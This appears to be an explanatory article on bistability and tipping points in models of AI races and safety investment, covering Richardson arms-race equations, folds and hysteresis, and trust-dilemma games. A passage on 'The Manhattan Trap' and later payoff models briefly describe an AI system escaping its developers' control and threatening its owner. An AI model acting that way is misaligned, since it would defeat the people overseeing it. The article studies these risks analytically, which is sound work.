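# Multiple stable equilibria in dynamic models of AI governance and safety investment

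## What it means for a governance model to have two stable regimes

In mathematical models of AI competition, rival nations or firms decide over time how fast to advance their systems and how much effort to put into making them safe. Some of these models settle into one of two lasting states, either a race in which everyone puts little effort into safety or mutual restraint in which everyone puts in a good deal. Levels of effort in between are temporary. A model with this property has multiple stable equilibria. This matters for policy because a small improvement may not last in such a model.

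Suppose two nations each devote 10% of their AI effort to safety, then sign an agreement that raises the share to 30%. The share might stay near 30%, or settle at 20%, and a later agreement could build on that. Or it might fall back to 10% within a few years, because 30% was below the level at which the two nations would have kept raising it on their own. This question matters in practice because real agreements are modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments would begin a dialogue, with a meeting due by November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an understanding between the two presidents that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks includes it.

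### Capability, safety share and the links between rivals

The models depend mainly on two quantities, capability and the safety share. Capability is how advanced a nation's or firm's AI systems are, which the models treat as one number that changes over time. The safety share, written s, is the fraction of an actor's AI effort that goes to safety, between 0 and 1. Measuring s for a real country is hard. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese one. These are counts, not fractions of either country's AI work, so the 10% above is invented.

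Faster development can make a nation lose ground on safety even if its safety share stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by Carlsmith in which an actor deploys AI safely only if its safety range, the highest capability it can handle safely, is above its capability frontier, the level it has already reached. Safety research raises the range and capability research raises the frontier. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to use the systems at each level for safety work before newer ones replace them.

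Fear of falling behind is the usual explanation for why one nation's choice depends on the other's, but the version in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) produces only one regime. The paper defines a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number measuring the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of a state's own capability, and the state can't influence its rival's, so it does best to cut safety to the minimum whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma with a single outcome in which safety is low.

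A second regime needs something that makes restraint more attractive when the rival is also restrained. Reciprocity can do this if governments match each other's safety effort, and so can a shared risk of disaster. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose profits would both end permanently in a disaster. The danger grows with the distance between the leading firm's capability and a safety threshold. If the leader slows down but its rival races past it, the danger soon returns.

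In that model, firms choose their speed, but the safety threshold advances at a fixed rate regardless of their choices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats the rate of safety learning as exogenous and leaves the choice of safety investment to companion work. Results of this kind concern restraint in speed, and applying them to the safety share requires an additional argument.

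### A ball on a surface with two hollows

For the definitions it helps to set capability aside and to suppose that both nations always have the same share s. A law of motion is a rule that gives the rate at which s changes, for every value that s can take. Here is an invented one:

ds/dt = h − (s − 0.1)(s − 0.4)(s − 0.8)

The letter h stands for a standing incentive from outside, such as a subsidy or an inspected treaty obligation. When h is zero, the rule corresponds to a ball on a surface with hollows at s = 0.1 and s = 0.8 and a ridge between them at s = 0.4. The ball's position is the current share, and it rolls slowly downhill without gathering momentum.

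A rest point is a state that the model stays in unless something disturbs it. This surface has three, the two hollows and the top of the ridge. A rest point is stable if the ball rolls back after a small push, so only the hollows are stable. An attractor is a state, or a lasting pattern, to which the model returns after small disturbances. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the model ends there. Here, the lower hollow's basin is every share below 0.4, and the upper hollow's is every share above 0.4. The threshold is the unstable state that divides the basins. Bistability means that the model has two attractors under the same law of motion and parameter values.

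Under this rule, the two nations' agreement fails, and the share falls from 0.30 back to 0.10. If they had raised it to 0.45, it would have climbed to 0.80 without further help.

That conclusion depends on the kind of agreement, though. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, distinguish a pulse, which moves the state but leaves the conditions alone, from a press, which changes the conditions and keeps them changed. The agreement above was a pulse, because it moved the ball without changing the surface. A press changes h, which reshapes the surface. With h at 0.006, the lower hollow shifts from 0.10 to about 0.13, and the share stays there for as long as the incentive lasts. So even in a bistable model, a modest agreement can bring a modest, lasting improvement, provided it changes the incentives and keeps them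 changed.

A large enough incentive h eliminates the lower stable equilibrium. As h rises, this equilibrium and the unstable one above it move towards each other, and at h ≈ 0.0126 they meet at a share of about 0.23 and vanish. This is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Beyond it, only the upper stable equilibrium remains, and the share climbs to about 0.84. If the incentive is then removed, the share settles at 0.80 and does not return to 0.10. This is hysteresis, a change of regime that remains after the parameter change that caused it is undone. To bring the share back down, h would have to fall below about −0.021. Bistability is attractive for policy because a temporary effort can raise the share permanently, but a temporary crisis can also lower it permanently.

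Random shocks can also push the ball over the ridge from one hollow to the other, as in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015), where the surface keeps its shape. How often this happens depends on how high the ball has to climb. On the surface above (with h at zero), the climb out of the upper hollow is a little over twice as high as the climb out of the lower one. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023) considers both the case where a hollow disappears under the ball and the case where a disturbance carries the ball over the ridge while the hollow is still there.

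Much of this vocabulary took its present form in ecology, where a shallow lake may stay clear or stay murky at the same level of nutrients. A general result used in ecology is that two separate rest points require positive feedback somewhere in the system, meaning a chain of influences that amplifies a disturbance. As Paige and colleagues recount, Soulé proved this in full generality in 2003. Positive feedback alone, however, does not guarantee two regimes. Nations that copy each other's safety cuts form such a chain. Less obviously, so do nations that each relax when the other becomes more careful, because two negative influences in a loop together amplify a disturbance. If this second loop does produce two regimes, each would probably have one careful nation and one careless one, with the roles swapped between regimes.

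*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that when many variables interact, a true surface of this kind usually does not exist. There are still basins and thresholds, but the threshold is a boundary line or sheet rather than the single top of a ridge. If capability grows forever, the model as a whole never comes to rest, so the definition of an attractor has to allow for lasting patterns.

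### Several equilibria, several attractors, two clusters

Writers on AI races use phrases like "two stable regimes" to make three different claims: that a game has several strategic equilibria, that one law of motion has several attractors, and that observed or simulated outcomes fall into two groups. Each can be true while the other two are false.

A strategic equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies from which no actor gains by departing alone. Suppose two nations choose once, at the same moment, whether to race or hold back, and each prefers holding back only if the other does (a trust dilemma). Both racing and both holding back are equilibria. But the game ends with that choice, so it has no attractors, and if mistrust is universal, every pair of nations races and the outcomes form one group. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a game that unfolds over time can also have two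 strategic equilibria. At intermediate levels of danger, racing at full speed and pacing, which means holding the frontier to the speed at which safety advances, are both equilibria under identical parameters. Which one the firms play depends on what each expects of the other, and no change to the state of the world moves them from one to the other.

The invented equation is an example of a model with several attractors but no game. It describes drift, and nobody in it optimises anything. If every pair of nations starts below 0.4, all of them end at 0.10 in a single cluster. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, publish a similar model, with two equations for an attacker's AI capability and a defender's stock of preventive measures. The plane of possible states splits into one region from which the danger shrinks to nothing and another from which it grows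 without limit. They state that their system has no optimising player and no equilibrium concept. It is also an imperfect example of bistability, because neither outcome is a rest point.

Data can form two clusters without multiple attractors or a game. Suppose that half of all countries follow the rule ds/dt = 0.1 − s and the other half, with different institutions, follow ds/dt = 0.8 − s. Each rule has exactly one attractor and involves no game, but a chart of the world's safety shares will show two sharp peaks. Ecologists have long disagreed about a similar pattern in the tropics, where satellite data on tree cover show two peaks, forest and savanna, at intermediate rainfall. Most researchers credit fire, which keeps savanna open and fails to spread in dense forest, while critics suspect that the places simply differ. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses the word "regimes" for early and late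 AI races, according to whether the final prize outweighs the gains from each round of development. Those regimes are two ranges of a parameter rather than two attractors.

To test a simulated model for two stable regimes, a researcher can hold every parameter fixed, start runs from different shares, and check whether they settle in different places. This is quick in a simulation, but Paige and colleagues concede that it can't be done with lakes at full scale, and it is even less feasible with great powers. A single peak in observed data doesn't rule out bistability either, because two peaks appear only if the observed cases started in both basins of attraction and have had time to settle.

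### Intermediate outcomes

An intermediate governance outcome is a lasting level of safety effort or restraint between an unrestrained race and full mutual restraint. The statement "partial governance cannot work" might mean that such an outcome is impossible, that it is unstable, or that it is rare, and each claim requires different evidence.

A lasting outcome between the two regimes is impossible if the model has no rest point or lasting pattern there and no available policy creates one. Sometimes the model's setup guarantees this. If each nation can only "race" or "restrain", the model cannot represent a nation that partly restrains itself, so the absence of partial restraint is an assumption rather than a finding.

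A level is unstable if it is a rest point but small disturbances from it grow. In the invented equation, a constant incentive h of 0.012 makes a share of 0.20 stable, but no constant incentive can stabilize a share between about 0.23 and 0.64. The right value of h makes 0.50 a rest point, for example, but any small disturbance then moves the share further away. An unstable share may still be attainable if someone keeps adjusting the incentive.

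An intermediate outcome is rare if a stable state exists between the two regimes but few starting points lead to it, or if only a narrow range of parameters produces that state. Counting simulated outcomes can show how rare it is among the cases the modeller chose to simulate, but can't establish that it is impossible.

Slow passage makes stable regimes harder to identify. With h at 0.013, just beyond the fold, the share takes more than 180 units of time to get from 0.10 to 0.50, whereas a small disturbance around 0.10 with no incentive largely fades in about five. An observer who watched for 50 units would wrongly report a stable intermediate outcome.

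The kinds of evidence on these questions differ in what they can show. Arms-race equations and games can prove that two regimes follow from stated assumptions and can locate the threshold, but they can't show whether nations behave as assumed. Models of populations that copy successful strategies show which kinds of conduct spread, and large simulations show how often a pattern appears as the parameters vary. Experiments and policy games put actual decision-makers into a simplified race, where researchers can repeat the same starting conditions. The conduct of states and laboratories is the only direct evidence about the real contest, but it is a single history that nobody can rerun from a different start.

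## Arms-race equations and a worked model of two nations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wrote the best-known equations for a race between two nations. They allow only one rest point, so they can't produce two stable regimes, but they can produce a threshold. If x and y are the two nations' levels of armament, the equations are:

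dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The constants k and l measure how strongly each nation arms in response to the other, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each nation back. The constants g and h represent grievances, and are positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one. Neither nation plans ahead in this model. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

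The same mathematics applies to armaments and to the safety share, because in both cases each nation raises or lowers its level when its rival does. A high level is the bad outcome for armaments but the good one for the safety share.

### When a race settles down

At a rest point both rates of change are zero. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from that point. The grievances then drop out:

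dX/dt = kY − aX

dY/dt = lX − bY

Any disturbance is a mixture of two patterns, each of which grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where λ is a solution of

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both solutions are real. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, the product is positive, so both solutions must be negative because their sum is negative. Every disturbance then dies out, and the rest point is stable. If ab < kl, one solution is positive and the disturbance grows.

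To see why, suppose nation 1 adds one unit of arms and keeps it. Nation 2 ends up l/b units higher. This ratio is nation 2's response slope, the eventual change in its arms level per unit change in its rival's. If nation 1 then reacts to that increase, it adds a further (k/a)(l/b) units, where k/a is its own response slope. When ab > kl, the product of the two slopes is below 1, so each round of the exchange is smaller than the last. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, put Richardson's model in terms of reaction curves, which show one side's best stock of weapons for each stock the other might hold. The response slope is the steepness of such a curve.

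With a = b = 2, k = l = 1 and g = h = 3, the rest point is (3, 3), which is stable because ab = 4 is greater than kl = 1. If diplomacy lowers both grievances from 3 to 2, the rest point moves to (2, 2) and the nations settle there. This partial progress lasts as long as the grievances stay lower.

Now take a = b = 1, k = l = 2 and g = h = −3. The rest point is again (3, 3), but ab is 1 and kl is 4, so it is unstable. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows what happens:

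d(x + y)/dt = (x + y) − 6

d(x − y)/dt = −3(x − y)

The difference between the nations shrinks quickly, while their total moves further from 6. From (4, 3) the total is 6 + e^t, or about 26 after three units of time. From (3, 2) it is 6 − e^t, and both nations reach zero after about 1.8 units. How the arms are divided at the start doesn't affect the outcome. If one nation has 7 units and the other none, both end up racing, and if one has 5 and the other none, both disarm.

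Both grievances are negative here, so neither nation has a quarrel with the other, but they still race if they start with too many weapons. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* highlight this case. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is only defensiveness.

The unstable case has a threshold, the line x + y = 6, but it is not bistable in the sense defined earlier. As Smith explains, the equilibrium conditions are two straight lines, which cross at most once unless they coincide. Above the threshold, arms grow without limit. Below it, they stop at zero only because a nation can't have a negative number of weapons, a limit the equations don't include.

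### How well the equations describe real races

Richardson applied the equations to the years before 1914, with France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. He gave both sides the same constants, which leaves a single equation for their total spending, and he treated trade between them as the opposite of arms. According to *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, the four countries' defence budgets totalled £199.2 million in 1909 and then rose by £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million in successive years. Plotted against total spending, these increases lie close to a straight line that reaches zero at about £195 million. In the model, this is the threshold, and the four countries were only about £4 million above it in 1909.

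The fit is striking, but it uses only four points, and the line has two adjustable constants. Smith adds that the budgets would look the same if they grew exponentially for internal reasons, such as the influence of a military-industrial complex, and neither side reacted to the other. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, counted only three great arms races in history, too few for reliable statistics, and called treating nations with differential equations a caricature.

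Later attempts to estimate the equations from military budgets have found limited evidence for them. India and Pakistan looked like a better case, with some signs of a steady action-reaction pattern between 1962 and 1997. According to Smith, the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

The stability condition also depends on what each nation reacts to. In a version Richardson based on rivalry, each nation responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. If K and L are the strengths of the two reactions, the condition becomes (a + K)(b + L) > KL, which always holds, so there is no threshold and no runaway race. Richardson thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur. But fear of falling behind is also a reaction to a gap, so including it in a model of a race between AI developers may not produce a spiral.

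In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) find that a long enough lag in the nations' reactions destabilises the rest point even when ab > kl. They also find that the critical lag is a third of what an earlier author had calculated. In the stable example above, their formula gives a critical lag of about 0.52 units of time. With a longer lag, the two nations overshoot the rest point in turn and the swings grow.

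In that model, though, a nation also reacts late to its own stock of weapons, and the result depends on this. If nations react late only to their rival's stock, ab > kl guarantees stability for any lag, because each round of reactions is still smaller than the one before.

Stability is harder to achieve with more nations. Smith notes that every pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. Suppose each nation's own restraint is 1 and its reaction to each rival is 0.6. Any two nations are stable, since 0.6 × 0.6 is below 1. With three, each nation's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint, so all three race.

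### Regions of stability

In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator (1974) model nations that deliberate about how much to arm. Each country divides its income between consumption and missiles, and it values missiles according to how a nuclear war would go. They prove that an equilibrium level of armaments exists. It is stable if each side takes the other's current stock as given. They also cite an earlier result of Brito's that forecasting a rival's future stock from its current rate of build-up can call stability into question.

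In later work, they instead examine whether the two missile stocks would deter an attack. A simplified example with invented numbers shows that smaller stocks can make both sides less safe. Suppose that each missile in a surprise attack destroys half an enemy missile on average, and that no government will attack if at least 100 enemy missiles would survive to retaliate. If each side has 300 missiles, 150 would survive an attack, so both sides are safe. If each side has 150, only 75 would survive, and neither side can deter the other.

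A graph of one nation's missile stock against the other's therefore has safe regions and dangerous ones. Two nations that disarm from 300 missiles to 150 leave the safe region, and two that arm from 150 to 300 enter it. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) concludes from this that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race to war, depending on where the stocks start and end.

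These regions show whether anyone would gain by attacking at the present stocks, not where the stocks will go next, so they are not basins of attraction. Smith likewise separates arms-race stability from strategic stability. In the AI case, two nations might settle at a steady level of safety effort that still leaves them in danger.

The regions also depend heavily on the assumptions. Thomas Mayer changed the conditions for deterrence and attack and reached different conclusions in some cases. Intriligator and Brito (1986) replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* that changing the assumptions can of course change the results dramatically.

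Nagaraj and Lee place their model of an AI attacker and a defender in this tradition. From Richardson it has two coupled equations, and from Intriligator and Brito the question of when a build-up carries the system across a threshold. With A for the attacker's capability and P for the defender's stock of preventive measures, the equations are:

dA/dt = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = p − ξA

Prevention slows the growth of capability with a strength set by θ, and capability reduces prevention at the rate ξ, because a more capable attacker finds new ways to do harm. The constant p is the rate at which the defender adds protection, μ is the attacker's natural growth rate, and δ is the rate at which the attacker's capability decays. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the only rest point with an active attacker is at A = 0.60 and P = 1.61. It is a saddle, so a few exact paths lead into it and all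 others eventually move away, as at (3, 3) in Richardson's unstable case.

The threshold depends on the ratio p/ξ, so doubling the rate at which the defender adds protection also doubles the attacker's capability at the rest point, from 0.60 to 1.20. The model describes an attacker and a defender with opposing goals, and doesn't cover two nations that each choose how much to spend on safety.

### Two nations with a curved response

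A model must be nonlinear to have two stable regimes. According to Smith, Brito and Intriligator argued in 1999 that new military technologies with increasing returns could allow several equilibria, and that arms control might then move nations from a high equilibrium to a low one.

Some models build in the two regimes directly. *Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks* (2019) gives each place on a map a cubic equation with up to three rest points, two stable and one unstable between them. Each place has its own critical size, below which it shrinks, so it would have two regimes even without neighbours. For AI governance, the more interesting possibility is that the regimes arise from how nations respond to each other.

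The following model has that property. Its numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody has calibrated it to data. Each nation's safety share moves towards a target that depends on its rival's share:

ds₁/dt = −s₁ + f(s₂)

ds₂/dt = −s₂ + f(s₁)

f(s) = a + b s²/(0.27 + s²), with a = 1/15 and b = 14/15

The letters a and b have new meanings here. The constant a is the share a nation would maintain if its rival did nothing for safety, so domestic law or public pressure would raise it. The constant b is the most the nation would add to match its rival. The nation adds half of b when its rival's share reaches the half-saturation point of 0.52, the square root of 0.27. If its rival's share never changed, a nation would settle at exactly one share, so neither nation has two regimes on its own.

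If both nations have the same share s, they are at rest when f(s) = s. This happens at three shares:

| Share | f(s) | Response slope | Small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/15 + 1/30 = 0.1 | 0.64 | shrinks at rate 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 1/15 + 7/30 = 0.3 | 1.17 | grows at rate 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 1/15 + 8/15 = 0.6 | 0.76 | shrinks at rate 0.24 |

The response slope is the derivative of f, 0.54bs/(0.27 + s²)². Near a rest point, the model behaves like Richardson's equations with his a and b equal to 1 and his k and l equal to this slope. His condition ab > kl then means that the slope is below 1.

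If both nations move from 0.30 to 0.31, each one's target becomes about 0.312, which is above their current level, so they keep climbing. If both move from 0.60 to 0.61, the target is only about 0.608, so they come back down.

The two nations have equal shares at every rest point of the model. Suppose instead that s₁ were larger than s₂ at some rest point. Because f is increasing, f(s₁) would be larger than f(s₂). But at rest f(s₁) equals s₂ and f(s₂) equals s₁, so s₂ would be larger than s₁, a contradiction. (If nations relaxed when their rivals became more careful, f would be decreasing and the argument would fail.) The model also has no endless cycles, because any region of starting states shrinks steadily in area, while the region inside a closed loop would keep its area. Every pair of nations therefore settles at equal shares, which are 0.1 or 0.6 unless the pair starts exactly on the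 threshold.

The threshold between the two regimes runs through (0.3, 0.3) and stays close to the line where the shares sum to 0.6. If the nations start at 0.5 and 0.15, both climb to 0.6, so one careful nation can raise a careless one's share. If they start at 0.4 and 0.1, both end at 0.1.

### Folds and the unattainable band

Raising a lifts the whole curve without changing its steepness. Increasing a from 0.067 to 0.075 moves the lower regime from 0.10 to 0.13, and it remains stable. The gain is more than three times the increase in a because each nation also responds to the other's improvement.

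Further increases in a raise the shares by larger amounts until a reaches about 0.080. The lower regime, where the shares have reached 0.18, then disappears in a fold, and the shares climb to about 0.65. If a decreases instead, the shares in the upper regime fall gradually to 0.46. That regime disappears in a second fold at about 0.050, and the shares drop to 0.06. Both regimes exist only when a is between these two folds.

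The response slope is above 1 for shares between about 0.18 and 0.46. Since a does not affect the slope, no constant value of a makes a share in that band stable. In this model, the claim that partial governance cannot last holds within the band, which covers more than a quarter of all possible shares. The claim is too broad, however, because stable shares exist both below 0.18 and above 0.46.

The folds also produce hysteresis. If both nations start at 0.1 and a rises to 0.085, they climb to about 0.66. If a then returns to 0.067, they settle at 0.6 rather than 0.1, provided the increase lasted long enough for them to pass 0.3. The race would return only if a fell below 0.050, and a would then have to rise above 0.080 to end it again.

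### Sensitivity to the response curve

The band depends on b, the strength of matching. The curve is steepest at a share of 0.3, where its slope is 1.25b. If b is below 0.8, the slope is below 1 everywhere, so the band disappears and a suitable a can make any share attainable. With b = 0.7 and a = 0.125, for example, both nations settle at 0.3.

But weaker matching also removes the regime of restraint. With b = 0.8 and a still at 1/15, the only rest point is at a share of about 0.09. Holding both nations at 0.6 would require raising a to about 0.14, more than twice its original value, and keeping it there. The strong reciprocity that makes middle levels unstable therefore also lets both nations stay at a high level with a smaller a.

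The form of the curve matters as much as b does. With s² in the response, a nation largely ignores small efforts by its rival and then responds strongly over a middle range, so the curve is S-shaped. One could defend this on the ground that a rival's small effort might be only for show. One could equally suppose that the first steps count most, and write the response with s in place of s²:

f(s) = a + b s/(0.52 + s)

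With the same a, b and half-saturation point, this curve starts above the line f(s) = s and bends downwards throughout, so it crosses the line only once, at about 0.54. The race has disappeared, and so has the threshold. A higher power has the opposite effect and widens the band. The table compares these cases, with the half-saturation point at 0.52 throughout and a never below zero:

| Response | Two regimes when a is between | Shares that no constant a makes stable |
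|---|---|---|
| s², b = 14/15 | 0.050 and 0.080 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| s², b = 0.85 | 0.084 and 0.091 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| s², b below 0.8 | never | none |
| s⁴, b = 14/15 | 0 and 0.21 | 0.29 to 0.78 |
| s, b = 14/15 | never | below 0.41 |

The entry for the plain *s* response reflects how readily nations match even small efforts under that curve, which keeps them from staying at a low share unless *a* is negative.

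It would be hard to tell from data which curve is right. The curves with s and s² differ by less than 0.04 for rivals' shares between 0.45 and 0.60, but they differ more at low shares. Against a rival at 0.1, a nation aims for 0.10 under one curve and 0.22 under the other. An analyst would therefore need good measurements of how nations respond to rivals that do very little, and Smith finds that even estimates from decades of military budgets are sensitive to the choice of functional form. The two regimes in this illustration thus result from an assumed S-shape, and published simulations also have to choose a response curve.

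### Adding capability

So far the nations have had no AI systems to make safe. Let c be a nation's capability, growing according to

dc/dt = g(1 − s)

where g is now the speed of development when nothing goes to safety. Capability never comes to rest, but its growth rate does. It is 0.9g in the race and 0.4g under restraint, so the race is more than twice as fast. As long as the shares do not depend on capability, the two regimes and the threshold stay where they were. A lead opened up early on also remains for good, since both nations end with equal shares and so grow at the same speed.

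Next suppose that a nation with a lead feels able to spend more on safety, while a nation that is behind cuts back to catch up. With m for the strength of this effect, the equations become:

ds₁/dt = −s₁ + f(s₂) + m(c₁ − c₂)

ds₂/dt = −s₂ + f(s₁) − m(c₁ − c₂)

Let u be the difference between the safety shares, s₁ − s₂, and D the capability gap, c₁ − c₂. Close to a regime with response slope q, they follow

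du/dt = −(1 + q)u + 2mD

dD/dt = −gu

Disturbances again grow or shrink like e^(λt), and this time λ solves

λ² + (1 + q)λ + 2mg = 0

All the coefficients are positive, so both solutions have negative real parts and the gap closes. The leader's extra safety work slows it down, while the follower gains speed by cutting its own safety work. With g = 0.1 and m = 0.5 in the upper regime, a small gap halves about every 12 units of time.

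If the signs are reversed, the leader cuts safety to extend its lead and the follower becomes more careful. The last term in the equation for λ then changes to −2mg. The two solutions now have a negative product, so one of them is positive and the gap widens, doubling about every 13 units with the same numbers. Shares can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the gap can't keep doubling at this rate. Eventually the leader spends nothing on safety and the follower spends nothing on capability, and the gap grows at the constant speed g.

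In both cases, a small gap has equal and opposite effects on the two shares, so the average share behaves as before. The slope at each rest point still determines whether the average share is stable there.

Suppose instead that something outside the model holds the gap at a large value, 0.6, with m = 0.5 and the original signs, so that the leader's target is 0.3 higher and the follower's 0.3 lower. The two nations can then no longer settle together at either the race level of 0.1 or the restraint level of 0.6. The only rest point has the leader at 0.6 and the follower at 0.3, since f(0.3) + 0.3 = 0.6 and f(0.6) − 0.3 = 0.3. It is stable because the product of the two response slopes, 1.17 and 0.76, is 0.89, which is less than 1. The follower's share of 0.3 lies well inside the band that no common value of a can stabilise, so in this model unequal nations can hold an intermediate level that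 equal nations cannot.

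## Games in which racing and restraint are both equilibria

The equations for two nations used an assumed curve for each nation's response to its rival. Game theory instead derives that response from what each government wants. In the simplest games, two governments choose once, simultaneously, whether to race or show restraint. A government's payoff is R if both show restraint, P if both race, T if it alone races, and S if it alone shows restraint.

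Let T be a government's payoff from racing while its rival holds back, R from mutual restraint, P from mutual racing, and S from holding back while its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, R is the largest payoff and P is larger than S, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. The two games differ only in the order of R and T, which determines whether a government would take advantage of a rival that is holding back.

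### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose a government in a trust dilemma thinks that its rival will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is better if p is above

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a government loses by restraining itself when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival restrains itself. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, these losses are 2 and 1, so p* is 2/3. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60% expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 70%, it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it restrains itself. Both governments value mutual restraint twice as highly as mutual racing, but each will restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the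 same is at least 2/3.

In a third equilibrium, each government restrains itself with probability 2/3. Each government still ends up either racing or not, so the 2/3 does not mean partial restraint.

Some AI executives talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would call for a halt if all his rivals were certain to join it. He answered "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026), and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have a reason to say the same thing, because it also gains when its rivals hold back.

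### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence and holding back are both equilibria. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from two premises that supporters of an American race already need. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first.

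They derive three dangers from these premises. First, a rival that sees the project as a threat to its survival has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, and it may judge that a limited attack would not escalate. Second, the racing state could lose control of the system it builds. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its owner, and a sudden leap leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Third, if the state keeps control, its democratic institutions may be unable to check the power of the few people who direct the system. Given these dangers, a state would rather not build superintelligence if its rival doesn't, so R > T. Falling under a rival's power is still among the worst outcomes, so P > S.

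The danger to democracy fits the second premise least well. It threatens citizens and institutions more than the state's survival, and officials who expect to direct the system might see it as a benefit.

How much the two states must trust each other depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 (their table has this order only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player). With these numbers, p* is 1/9, so a state would restrain itself even if it thought its rival would probably race. They conclude that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

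Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. The United States is about to build superintelligence, is 90% confident of controlling it, and cares only about survival. If it holds back, China may build superintelligence instead, which the United States considers no better than extinction. The payoffs are therefore R = 1, T = P = 0.9 and S = 0, which makes p* 0.9. The example puts the chance that China builds superintelligence at 20%, so the United States goes ahead. With payoffs of this kind, p* always equals the chance of building superintelligence safely, so it falls to a half only when the chance of losing control rises to a half.

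Katzke and Futerman add that less trust is needed as the gap between the two equilibria widens. This holds if R rises or P falls while the other payoffs stay the same. But the necessary trust also depends on T. If T is 9.5 in their table instead of 2, p* is 2/3, even though mutual restraint is still worth ten times as much as mutual racing.

The main objection is that states may value winning for its own sake, which the second premise excludes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, contains a model that shows how much this matters. The winner of the race gains W and the loser loses W. Whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability q, at a cost of D to both sides. If neither side builds it, both get zero. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative if

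q > W/(W + D)

The game is a trust dilemma above this value of q and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold is a 10% chance of losing control if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. A reader commenting under the post suggests that W might be that large because the winner could shape the entire long-run future, and an individual leader might hope to escape death from ageing.

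According to the post, the switch doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. Fear of losing therefore can't turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust that restraint requires. With D = 9W and q = 20%, the required trust p* rises from 0.44 to 0.62 when the harm from losing rises from W to 3W.

The same distinction applies to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which says that nations will prefer a slim chance of survival as first mover to certain doom as follower. This preference means that P > S, which is true in both games. It doesn't show whether a state would race against a rival it knew was holding back.

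### How perceived benefit and danger change the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, build both games into one model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters economically and militarily. In the model, exactly one of two countries develops it. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. (In the earlier equations, c was capability.)

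Accelerating improves a country's expected prize by G = (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever the rival does. If the rival has chosen the baseline pace, accelerating also brings the cost c. If the rival is accelerating, both countries bear that cost anyway. So R − T is c − G, P − S is G, and the belief threshold is simply

p* = G/c

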